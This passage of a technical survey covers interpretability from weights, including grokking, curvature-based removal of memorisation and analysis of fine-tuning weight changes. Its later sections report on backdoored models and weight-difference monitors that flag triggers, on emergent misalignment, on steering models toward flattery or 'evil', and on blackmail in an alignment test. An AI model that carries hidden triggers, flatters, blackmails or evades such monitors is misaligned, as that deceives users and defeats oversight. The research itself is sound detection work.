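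Many pieces had a recognisable role. One responded to "and", "or", "but" and "&". Two others worked together to detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". These are small learned generalisations, since each covers many sentences. The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 across a series of runs, even though the largest run allowed eight times as many pieces as the smallest. This suggests that the method was not simply cutting the same rules into finer parts.

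The reconstruction is still imperfect. Keeping only the important pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A longer search for damaging removals broke the decomposition completely, so some pieces labelled unimportant do matter in certain combinations.

The method has worked less well on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one matrix in each of three models. They gave an AI judge four texts on which one piece was active and a fifth from a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The judge was right 37% of the time for GPT-2 small, but only 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B, where guessing would give 20%. With their own method, it was right 68%, 62% and 57% of the time. Although they were comparing the older method with a competitor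 they had developed, they also tried settings that should have favoured the older one, and it stayed near chance on the larger models.

Cao and colleagues tie each piece of the weights to a feature in the model's internal states. They argue that this is necessary because a matrix has many decompositions, and the weights alone don't determine which one matches what the model does. The earlier methods also need data, because they run the network to decide whether a piece is important. Parameter decomposition therefore explains weights, but it needs inputs to do so.

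### Large weights that do no useful work

An analyst who has identified every feature can still misread the connections between them. In the toy network with five features in two dimensions, suppose the features' columns have length 1 and are evenly spaced around a circle. The weight from one feature to another is the dot product of their columns, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for features further apart. These weights exist only because five directions can't all be perpendicular in a plane, but an analyst might read the −0.81 as one feature strongly suppressing another, even though the features are unrelated. If one feature is present at a time, adding a constant of −0.31 and then applying a ReLU removes the effect of these weights.

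Researchers call such connections interference weights. Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic looked for them in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). They calculated the direct connections between the model's tokens, text positions, internal features and outputs. These all share just 256 dimensions. Writing out every connection separately gave about 331 million weights.

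In one example, the model has to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" is to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight therefore can't be a rule that the model learned from seeing the two tokens in sequence, and whenever it affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

Turner and colleagues measured two things about each weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness because removing it lowers the loss. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, the effectiveness is

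½ w² · average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the strength of the source feature and p is the probability of the token. Suppose two sources are equally active. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million then has an effectiveness of about 0.0000045, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has one of about 0.1. The smaller weight matters over 20,000 times as much.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. In other cases, size was a good guide to effectiveness. For example, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text were helpful, and they led to the fragments that make up Chinese characters.

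Large weights can also cancel out. One feature responded mainly to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights came from positions in the text. Position also affected the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancelled. An analyst who looked only at the direct weights would have concluded that the feature depends on position.

Telling real connections from spurious ones required a great deal of data. In the formula for effectiveness, w comes from the weights, but s and p come from running the model, and Turner and colleagues averaged them over 537 million tokens. Helpfulness also requires the correct next token, and calculating it took so much compute that they estimated it only for samples of weights, using up to a billion tokens for each.

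Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. The most effective of the remaining weights were nearly always helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. Nearly half of a random sample had positive helpfulness, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. This still leaves tens of millions of useful connections in a model with 2.9 million parameters, far too many to read one by one.

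Turner and colleagues suspect that better features would help more than a better way of ranking weights. Parameter decomposition might provide better features, but they expect similar interference between its pieces. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that nobody has yet tested whether parameter decomposition can separate real mechanisms from interference in a network where the interference is known.

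## Telling a general rule from memorised examples

Modular addition is one of the few tasks where researchers know exactly what rule a trained network has learned. It works like addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network trained on some of the possible sums often memorises them first and learns the general rule much later, so an analyst can compare the same network's weights before and after that change.

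Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

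### Addition on a circle

Each of the 113 possible answers is a class, and one rule serves them all. The network turns every number n into an angle, using a whole number k called the frequency:

angle of n = 2πkn/113

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and sums above 112 wrap round by themselves because a full turn changes nothing. Apart from differences in how strongly each frequency counts, the score of a candidate answer c is

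score of c = sum over frequencies of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each cosine is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. The network builds these cosines from the sines and cosines of a and b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

A single frequency would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, just short of a full turn. At k = 35 the same mistake scores −0.99, so the two frequencies together rule it out. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

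The rule also fixes the angles between class vectors. If the five frequencies are equally strong and use perpendicular directions, the cosine is −0.39 for any two neighbouring numbers and reaches its highest value, 0.52, for numbers 16 apart. A clustering algorithm would therefore put 20 closer to 36 than to 21, which would look like noise to anyone who didn't know the rule.

### Finding the waves

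The network's first matrix, the embedding, has 128 weights for each number. If the network uses the circular rule, each of the matrix's 128 rows should be a mixture of waves across the numbers 0 to 112. The table shows two pure waves for a smaller case, addition modulo 7, and a copy of the first wave with two entries swapped.

| Row of weights | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Strength at frequencies 1, 2 and 3 |
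|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 3.5, 0, 0 |
| Frequency 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0, 3.5, 0 |
| Frequency 1, two entries swapped | 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 2.8, 1.3, 1.6 |

All three rows contain the same seven numbers, so their histograms are identical. The same is true of 113 or any other prime, where cosine waves of different frequencies take the same values in a different order. The last column comes from a Fourier transform, which compares the row with a wave of each frequency:

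F_k = sum over n of w_n · e^(−2πikn/7)

The strength is the absolute value of F_k. A pure wave has non-zero strength at only one frequency, but a single swap spreads the strength over all three.

The singular values do not show the waves either. Renaming the numbers at random reorders the columns of the embedding, which leaves every singular value unchanged but destroys the waves.

When Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform along the number index, only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong, and the later layers made significant use of five of them. They then ran the network to check that it relied on these five frequencies. Removing any one of them from the network's outputs raised the loss significantly, while removing nearly everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

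The analyst has to know which transform to try. Numbers on a clock face have an obvious circular order, but most tasks lack such a clue. Choosing is difficult even within arithmetic. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that the number of strong frequencies is a good sign of progress for addition, while multiplication needs a different measure, based on whether each frequency leans towards sine or cosine. Multiplication has its own circular order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and listing the numbers in this order turns multiplication into addition of exponents.

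Even the right transform of the embedding doesn't fully identify the rule, because subtraction uses the same waves as addition and only combines them differently. An analyst also has to examine the later layers. The waves also don't show how the network learned the rule. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), a measure of how strongly neurons concentrate on one frequency averaged 0.43 in networks that grokked and 0.53 in networks that learned steadily.

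The number of neurons that carry the rule is also a poor guide. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer to add modulo 31. If a_j is the length of neuron j's outgoing weight vector, the effective number of neurons is

(sum of a_j)² / (sum of a_j²)

Under ordinary training, the effective number of neurons was close to 256 when the network had only memorised its examples and fell to about 154 as it learned the rule. The training method caused this concentration, so it is not reliable evidence of a rule. When Sager and colleagues gave every neuron a learning signal of the same size, the network learned the same circular rule with about 254 effective neurons. Its accuracy on unseen sums was 97.6%, compared with 99.8% under ordinary training.

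### Weight norm through the transition

The weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, is the simplest statistic to follow through grokking. Nanda and colleagues divide their main training run into three phases. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes. It built the circular rule between passes 1,400 and 9,400, but its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. In the final phase, which ended at pass 14,000, it lost most of what it had memorised and its accuracy on unseen sums jumped. The norm fell gradually while the rule formed and sharply during the final phase. They attribute this to weight decay, which favours the rule because it fits the data with smaller weights than memorisation does.

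Several later experiments support this account. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), 14 of 20 runs had a clear delay between memorisation and generalisation. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation, with a median ratio of 0.42. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width had similar norms when they generalised, and concluded that the rule becomes accessible once the norm falls below a threshold.

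Results from other networks contradict the idea of a threshold. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which networks without weight decay learned modular addition while their weight norm was rising, and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same for addition and subtraction. A falling norm does not guarantee generalisation either. In *Deep Grokking* (2024), the norms of several networks fell along nearly the same path, but the networks generalised differently.

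Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They first recorded the norm at which a network normally generalises. Then they trained new copies while holding the norm at a fixed multiple ρ of that value, between 0.85 and 1.15. The networks learned the rule at every setting, but the time they needed grew in proportion to

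e^(αρ)

with α at about 7.5 for four different task sizes. Raising ρ by 0.1 therefore roughly doubles the wait. If training stops too early, a slow network looks like one that can't generalise at all.

This experiment is more convincing than the correlations because Truong and colleagues controlled the norm directly. It also shows why the norm of a single finished network is hard to interpret, since the norm at which their networks normally generalised varied from about 49 to 63 with the strength of weight decay and from 42 to 67 with the size of the task. Layer normalisation, which most language models use, further weakens the connection between norm and generalisation because it rescales a layer's values whatever the size of the weights.

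Sager and colleagues got better results in one comparison with a more selective norm, which measures the weights only in directions where small changes leave the outputs on the training examples unchanged. Weight decay can remove this part of the weights without lowering training accuracy. At the end of training, this norm averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 for training methods that led to the rule, and between 26 and 135 for those that led only to memorisation. However, it did not predict whether a network would learn the rule within a single training method, and finding these directions requires the training data.

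### Rank through the transition

The circular rule needs two dimensions per frequency, one for the sine and one for the cosine. With five frequencies, ten directions are enough, and the rest of the spectrum can shrink to zero. Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, looked for this change using the effective rank:

effective rank = −(sum over i of p_i ln p_i), where p_i = σ_i / (sum of all σ)

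A matrix with 113 equal singular values scores 4.73, and one with ten equal values and zeros elsewhere scores 2.30. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change the score, because the effective rank depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values.

Yunis and colleagues trained transformers much like those of Nanda and colleagues. When they trained on 30% of the sums with strong weight decay, the effective rank dropped at the same time as the loss on unseen sums. Without weight decay, the network neither generalised nor developed a low rank. When they trained on 90% of the sums without weight decay, the network generalised with a low effective rank but a much higher norm than the network that grokked. Rank therefore tracked generalisation in a case where the norm would have been misleading.

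They also trained a simple network on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. Both versions fitted their training data perfectly, but the middle layers had a much higher rank with random labels. Clusterability had not distinguished the two cases. Effective rank also fell during training in larger networks for images, speech and text, but more gradually, much as the linear theory of growing modes would suggest.

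Yunis and colleagues acknowledge that high-rank networks might generalise too, and that nobody knows the lowest rank a given task needs. An analyst with a single trained network therefore has no clear value to compare its rank with. A low rank also doesn't identify which rule the network learned, since renaming the numbers leaves the rank unchanged.

Networks can also lose a rule after learning it. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a network on a small set of handwritten digits without weight decay. Its accuracy on new digits peaked after about a million steps and had fallen to about 50% by ten million, while its training accuracy stayed perfect. The weight norm and several other measures of progress did not reveal this collapse. The average tail exponent fell from 2.9 to 1.1, but it rose when a transformer trained on modular addition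 collapsed.

Their main warning sign was an outlier in a layer's spectrum after they shuffled its weights. Shuffling preserves the weights' values but not their arrangement, so the outlier probably came from a few very large weights. Such an outlier can show that something has gone wrong, but not which rule the network has lost.

### How much of weight space behaves alike

Local volume measures how far a network's weights can move before its behaviour changes. A network that has learned a simple rule should tolerate larger weight changes than one that has memorised many examples, because storing them all requires precise weights.

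Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, define the volume as the probability that randomly drawn initial weights would fall in a region around the trained ones where the outputs stay nearly the same. To estimate it, they choose a random direction and move the weights along it until the outputs differ by a set amount, then record the distance r. In the simplest version, the volume of a network with n weights is proportional to

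average over directions of rⁿ

The numbers are extreme because n is large. In a network with 3.4 million weights, increasing every r by 1% multiplies the volume by about 10^14,700. A few unusually long directions dominate the average, and random sampling nearly always misses them, so the estimate is in practice a lower bound. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling more often in directions where the loss is flat. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a probability of 1 in 10^360,000,000.

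One study tested whether overfitted networks occupy smaller regions of weight space by training two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one normally and the other to do well on its training images but badly on a separate set. As predicted, the second network had the smaller volume by the end of training. The difference appeared even when volume was measured on ordinary training images, where both networks behave the same.

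However, the second network had the larger volume for much of training, up to about 30,000 steps. Volume generally shrinks as a network learns, so a small volume can mean that a network has either memorised a lot or learned a lot. The comparison therefore makes sense only between networks that fit their training data about equally well.

EleutherAI, Scherlis and Belrose's research group, later tested whether local volume can expose misaligned language models. The group reasoned that a model with a hidden strategy might be more sensitive to changes in its weights. It used a benchmark of models deliberately trained to be aligned or misaligned. Random changes to the weights affected the misaligned models slightly less, on average, and separated the two kinds of model poorly. Random changes to the models' internal activations separated them well.

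EleutherAI also tried to detect unusual inputs by measuring the local volume for each one. This gave an AUC of 0.38, worse than guessing, and a modified version reached 0.57. The best alternative, which used activations, reached 0.76. The group then dropped this line of research. The failure on misaligned models is not very surprising, because a misaligned model may follow its bad rule consistently on new inputs, and that rule need not be more complicated than a good one.

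### Loss curvature

Loss curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. Earlier studies found high curvature around individual memorised examples, because the model's answer to each one depends on precise weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, a study from Goodfire, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) argue that this pattern reverses when curvature is averaged over many examples.

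Suppose that each of 1,000 memorised examples depends on its own direction in the weights. If that direction has a curvature of 100 for its own example and 0 for the others, its average curvature is 0.1. A direction that all 1,000 examples depend on, with a curvature of only 1 for each, has an average curvature of 1. Shared rules should therefore lie in directions with higher average curvature than memorised examples do.

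Calculating every curvature in a large model is impossible, so the team used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix, they ran the model on about 20 million tokens and recorded the features h entering the matrix and the slopes δ of the loss with respect to its outputs. Let v_j and μ_j be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the average of hhᵀ, and u_i and λ_i those of the average of δδᵀ. The matrix is a sum of pieces of the form u_i v_jᵀ, and

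curvature of piece (i, j) ≈ λ_i μ_j

In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, they kept the most curved pieces, up to 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. The share of a set of memorised passages that the model reproduced word for word fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity, roughly the number of next tokens it is choosing between, from 19.0 to 22.8.

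Other abilities suffered to different degrees.

| Task | Share of original performance after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised such sums or had a precise procedure that few other tasks use. Networks can do modular addition by a general rule, so low curvature is better evidence that a part of the weights is rarely used than that it stores memorised examples. The edit also harmed recall of facts about company chief executives, which were among the rarest in the test, far more than recall of common facts.

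An experiment with image classifiers gives a cleaner test, because the team gave random labels to 10% of the training images and so knew exactly what the network had memorised. Before the edit, the network gave the random label for 81.6% of these images and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The weights must already have contained a general rule for recognising these images, hidden by the memorised labels.

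The team also tried deleting the smallest singular values, which can be calculated without any inputs. In OLMo-2 7B this worked almost as well, leaving 3.0% of the memorised passages and 17.5% of the quotations. It was less effective for quotations in a smaller version of the model, and it recovered fewer true labels in the image classifier. The spectrum therefore contains some of the same information as the curvature. However, the team needed known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit, so nobody could yet use the curvature method on a model without already knowing some of what it had memorised.

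*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured curvature with respect to the inputs of image generators instead of their weights. The curvature for training images and for new images began to differ when a model started to memorise, but it did not indicate how many copies of a particular image the training data contained.

### Separating two rules in one network

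In 2023, two researchers used curvature for a harder problem, separating two general rules in the same network. They generated random patterns, gave each one a random label from 0 to 9, and built training images by averaging a handwritten digit with a pattern that had the same label. Either the digit or the pattern was enough to give the right answer. A network trained on these images reached about 95% accuracy and still got more than half right when it saw only digits or only patterns, so it had learned both rules. For the main experiments, the researchers trained it further until it did well on digits alone and on patterns alone.

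They then looked for a change to the weights that would damage one rule and spare the other. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has eigenvectors that show which weight changes raise the loss fastest. They took one of the leading eigenvectors v for the patterns and removed everything it shared with the leading eigenvectors for the digits, which form the columns of V:

change in weights = t · (I − VVᵀ)v

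As t grew, the network lost its ability to recognise patterns but could still recognise digits. The same method could also remove its ability to recognise digits while keeping its ability to recognise patterns. This is good evidence that the two rules depended on largely separate directions in the weights, at least among the most important directions.

The method needs separate examples for each rule, so the analyst must already know what the rules are. The researchers also tried to find rules without such examples, by pushing the weights of a modular-addition network steadily further from their trained values while keeping the loss low. Eventually one of the network's frequencies stopped working while the others remained intact, which showed which weights were responsible for it. They got this to work clearly only on modular addition and did not expect it to extend easily to large models.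 The computation needed to find the eigenvectors also grows roughly with the square of the number of weights.

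## Reading the weight changes made by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished network on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make a language model refuse dangerous requests. An analyst who has the weights from before and after can subtract one from the other and study only the change:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

### What the subtraction removes

Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned weights cancels most of what the model had already learned, such as grammar and geography, because both sets contain it. Separately trained networks are hard to compare because the order and scale of their hidden neurons are arbitrary. Subtraction avoids this problem because fine-tuning starts from the old weights and usually changes them only a little, so neuron 500 normally has much the same role before and after.

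The weight change from fine-tuning often has a low rank, or nearly so. Each training example adds a rank-one matrix, as in Papyan's derivation, and examples that teach the same lesson tend to add much the same few matrices. Their sum therefore has only a few large singular values. Many developers also impose a low rank by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is the change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 LoRA change depends on 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

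The 2,048 by 512 random matrix discussed earlier hid any signal weaker than about 0.71. Suppose that fine-tuning adds a signal of strength 0.5 and random changes a tenth as large as the original noise. After the original weights are subtracted from the fine-tuned ones, the largest singular value of the remaining noise is only 0.15, while the signal produces a singular value of 0.51. The corresponding singular vectors match the true directions with cosines of 0.99 and 0.98.

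In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of subtracting the ancestor's weights in image networks fine-tuned from common ancestors. They trained a second model to identify the classes of image a network had learned from, giving it either a single layer's raw weights or that layer's differences from the ancestor. Using differences raised accuracy from 91.1% to 96.8% for ResNets and from 92.4% to 95.9% for one type of vision transformer. For DINO, another type, accuracy stayed at 77.9%. The second model had the same design in both cases, so the gains came from the subtraction.

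### Weight arithmetic

The difference still mixes everything fine-tuning taught, including the topics of the examples and the style of the answers. One method removes more of what is unrelated to a trait by fine-tuning the same model twice, once towards the trait and once towards its opposite. To make the training data, researchers ask a model simple questions under an instruction to show the trait, such as flattering the user, and then under the opposite instruction. They delete the instructions before training, so the model has to learn to behave that way without being told to.

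Let θ₀ be all the original weights, f the change that both runs share, and t the part that depends on the trait. In the ideal case,

θ₊ = θ₀ + f + t

θ₋ = θ₀ + f − t

w = θ₊ − θ₋ = 2t

The original weights and the shared change both cancel. Adding a multiple of w to the model's weights should then strengthen the trait, and subtracting one should weaken it. Real changes need not add up this neatly, but the researchers suggest they roughly do because fine-tuning changes the weights so little. Any other difference between the two sets of answers, such as their length, also remains in w.

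The usual alternative is activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers compared the two methods on questions unlike the ones they had used to find the direction. On tests of flattery, activation steering was surprisingly weak and weight steering worked better, especially at changing what the model said and not just its tone. When they steered models towards "evil", weight steering also carried over better to multiple-choice questions about ethics, while activation steering caused more mismatches between a model's written reasoning and its final answer.

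A further test used a model trained never to refuse school mathematics problems. The researchers wanted it to refuse harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems, but had only blatantly harmful requests as examples. Weight steering achieved this, while activation steering did not. However, mixing the harmful requests and refusals into the training data also produced refusals that generalised surprisingly far, so this test gives little reason to prefer weight steering to ordinary training. The researchers also tried only one main form of activation steering and checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests.

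The direction w can also be used to detect the trait in other fine-tuning runs. A high cosine between w and a run's weight change suggests that the model is learning the trait. The researchers tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. With a few odd exceptions, the cosine with an "evil" direction distinguished runs that used such data from control runs. The method doesn't require finding a question that makes the model misbehave, and a developer could repeat the calculation on each copy saved during training.

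The number can't be interpreted without the control runs, because almost any resemblance between two fine-tuning runs is far above chance. Two random directions among ten million weights typically have a cosine of only about 0.0003. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and doubt that developers could do much with a single number that may be unreliable. They also expect the method to miss a model that reasons its way to bad behaviour during a task, because training might never have strengthened the trait that w represents.

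### Watch the Weights

Weight arithmetic requires someone to name the trait in advance. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) start from the weight difference, ΔW, alone. They apply singular value decomposition to ΔW for the attention output matrix and the feed-forward output matrix in every layer. They keep the 20 strongest output directions of each, which gives 1,120 directions for a model with 28 layers.

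The method then runs the model on ordinary conversations. At every token, it computes the cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction, and records the highest and lowest values for that direction. If a new conversation produces a value outside the recorded range for any direction, the method raises an alarm and widens that range. The weights determine which directions to monitor, but detection still requires activations.

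The rate of false alarms falls as the monitor sees more conversations. If ordinary conversations arrive in random order, the nth has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low on a given direction. With t directions, the chance that it triggers a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,120 directions, this limit falls to 1% after 224,000 conversations.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on two kinds of language model. Some had backdoors that made them answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Others had been through "unlearning", a form of fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge of a subject, and the monitor had to detect questions about that subject.

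| Fine-tuning | Target conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors added with LoRA, five types | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoors added by changing all weights, three types | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors added through poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning dangerous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
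| Unlearning harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

The paper's text gives a detection range of 93% to 100% for backdoors, but its table also includes a model at 67%. That model's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan believe these were common in the ordinary conversations and had already widened the normal range. Detection was much better when they repeated the test with rarer words.

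Choosing directions from the weights helped with one of the poisoned models. A standard analysis of activations separated prompts with the trigger from those without it when it had 313 examples of the trigger, but failed with only ten. A direction from the weight difference separated them cleanly, and finding it required no examples. But it was only the twelfth strongest direction in its matrix, so an analyst could not have picked it out by its singular value.

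The directions also affect behaviour. When Zhong and Raghunathan removed them from the activations of the model that had unlearned dangerous biology, the model regained 77% of its original score on that subject.

They then looked for unknown lessons in three public models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each model on the same million conversations and, for each direction, had GPT-5.1 summarise the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring conversations. Qwen had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emoji, while OLMo had one and Llama two. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be suitable, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Counting emoji directions therefore identified the model that used emoji most often but ranked the other two in the wrong order.

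All three models had directions associated with writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's training data are public, and such prompts made up about 0.1% of a sample. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the sample but produced no direction. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data can be present without changing a model's behaviour. Perhaps the model already handled politics much as the new examples required, so training on them changed little.

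Some labels may describe the conversations more than the fine-tuning. Between 47% and 67% of the labels for each model contained the word "multilingual", which is a high share for one thing learned in fine-tuning. Labelling random directions in the same way would show how many such labels appear by chance. This kind of audit also can't uncover a backdoor if none of the million conversations contains its trigger.

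### How broadly a lesson was learned

Developers often want to know how far the effects of fine-tuning will generalise beyond the training examples. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's attempts to shape the character of its Claude models often change behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts much like those of a blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail on that test but did not improve the results of a separate alignment assessment. The effects of training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, did generalise. Emergent misalignment is the opposite problem, in which narrow training changes behaviour much more broadly than anyone intended.

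The singular values of a weight change don't show whether it affects all conversations or only those on a particular topic. Suppose ΔW has rank one, with a singular value of 1 and an input direction v. The change affects only medical questions if v points along a feature that appears only in them, but it affects every conversation if v points along a feature present in all of them. The rank and singular value are the same in both cases.

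Training may still favour one kind of solution in a measurable way. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Anna and Ed describe how to produce a model that gives bad medical advice but behaves normally elsewhere, by penalising any change in its answers on other subjects during fine-tuning. A second paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, reports that the general solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. This helps explain why fine-tuning finds the general solution when nothing prevents it. But the comparison requires a narrow and a general model trained on the same lesson, and an analyst usually has only one model.

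The location of the change is a more practical clue. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five language models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often they gave it on others. If p_in is the share of unsafe answers on the training subject and p_out the share on another subject, the results approximately follow

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

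where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope β shows how strongly the lesson spreads as the model learns it better. Changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay hardly affected it. In the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the slopes for any one subject differed by at most 0.13 across the settings of either.

Restricting training to three consecutive layers had a larger effect. For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. If α were −0.5 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 90% of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself advice 62% of the time after early-layer training and 49% after late-layer training. If it gave unsafe medical advice only 20% of the time, those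 figures would be 15% and 21%. Late-layer training therefore limits the spread only once the model has learned to give unsafe medical advice most of the time, which agrees with the comparisons by Mukherjee and colleagues.

To find where a weight change is concentrated, an analyst can sum its squared entries in each layer. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) reports these sums for a model fine-tuned on a tutoring task with a bank of 100 phrases. The output layer held 75–93% of the total, and 748 of the model's 750 descriptions repeated the bank word for word. With more varied training data, the output layer's share was 66–80% in most cases and 41% in one. This fits the idea that shallow learning mainly changes weights near the output, but the two ranges overlap, so a share of 78% could come from either kind of training data.

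The rule about layers also depends on the trait. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to flatter users, the flattery generalised almost completely to other subjects, whichever layers they trained. They also chose which layers to train, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer. Their experiments do not show that the distribution of changes across layers in ordinary fine-tuning predicts how broadly a model generalises what it learned.

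Rank and tail exponents look less useful. *Benchmark Shadows* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model trained from scratch on varied data with models that spent the first half of training on narrower data. It concludes that changes in effective rank depend on the data, while the variance of the weight changes depends on the learning-rate schedule. The evidence on rank is mostly the shapes of plots. At the end of training, 78.6% of the weight matrices had a tail exponent between 2 and 6 with varied data, 81.3% with heavily repeated data and 77.2% with simplified text. Changing only the learning-rate schedule lowered the share to 61.2%, a much larger effect than either change to the data.

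The weight change alone may not show how far a lesson from fine-tuning spreads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from them how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The spread therefore depends partly on which questions the original model already represents as similar.

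*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations connected with a misaligned persona. When these directions were blocked in the activations throughout fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers on other subjects. When the weights were instead prevented from changing along the same directions, 26.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without intervention. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so they are not exactly comparable, but each had its own control.

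A short calculation shows how this can happen. If fine-tuning changes a layer's input from a to a′, the change in its output is

W_after·a′ − W_before·a = ΔW·a′ + W_before·(a′ − a)

The second term uses only the old weights. A small change in an early layer can activate a persona that later layers already contain, without changing the weights that produce it. An analyst who finds no weight change along a known "evil" direction therefore can't conclude that the model is safe.

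### When the difference misleads

Sometimes the earlier weights are not available. Zhong and Raghunathan tried applying their method to the final weights alone, and it detected some backdoors perfectly and others hardly better than chance. Shin and colleagues start instead from the average of several models fine-tuned from the same ancestor and adjust it during training. For image networks, this gave slightly better results than the true original weights. The average has a blind spot, however. If W_before + Δᵢ are the weights of model i, subtracting the average leaves

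Δᵢ − average of all Δ

This method cannot detect anything that all the models learned. For example, if every available version of a model had the same safety training, the method could not reveal what that training did.

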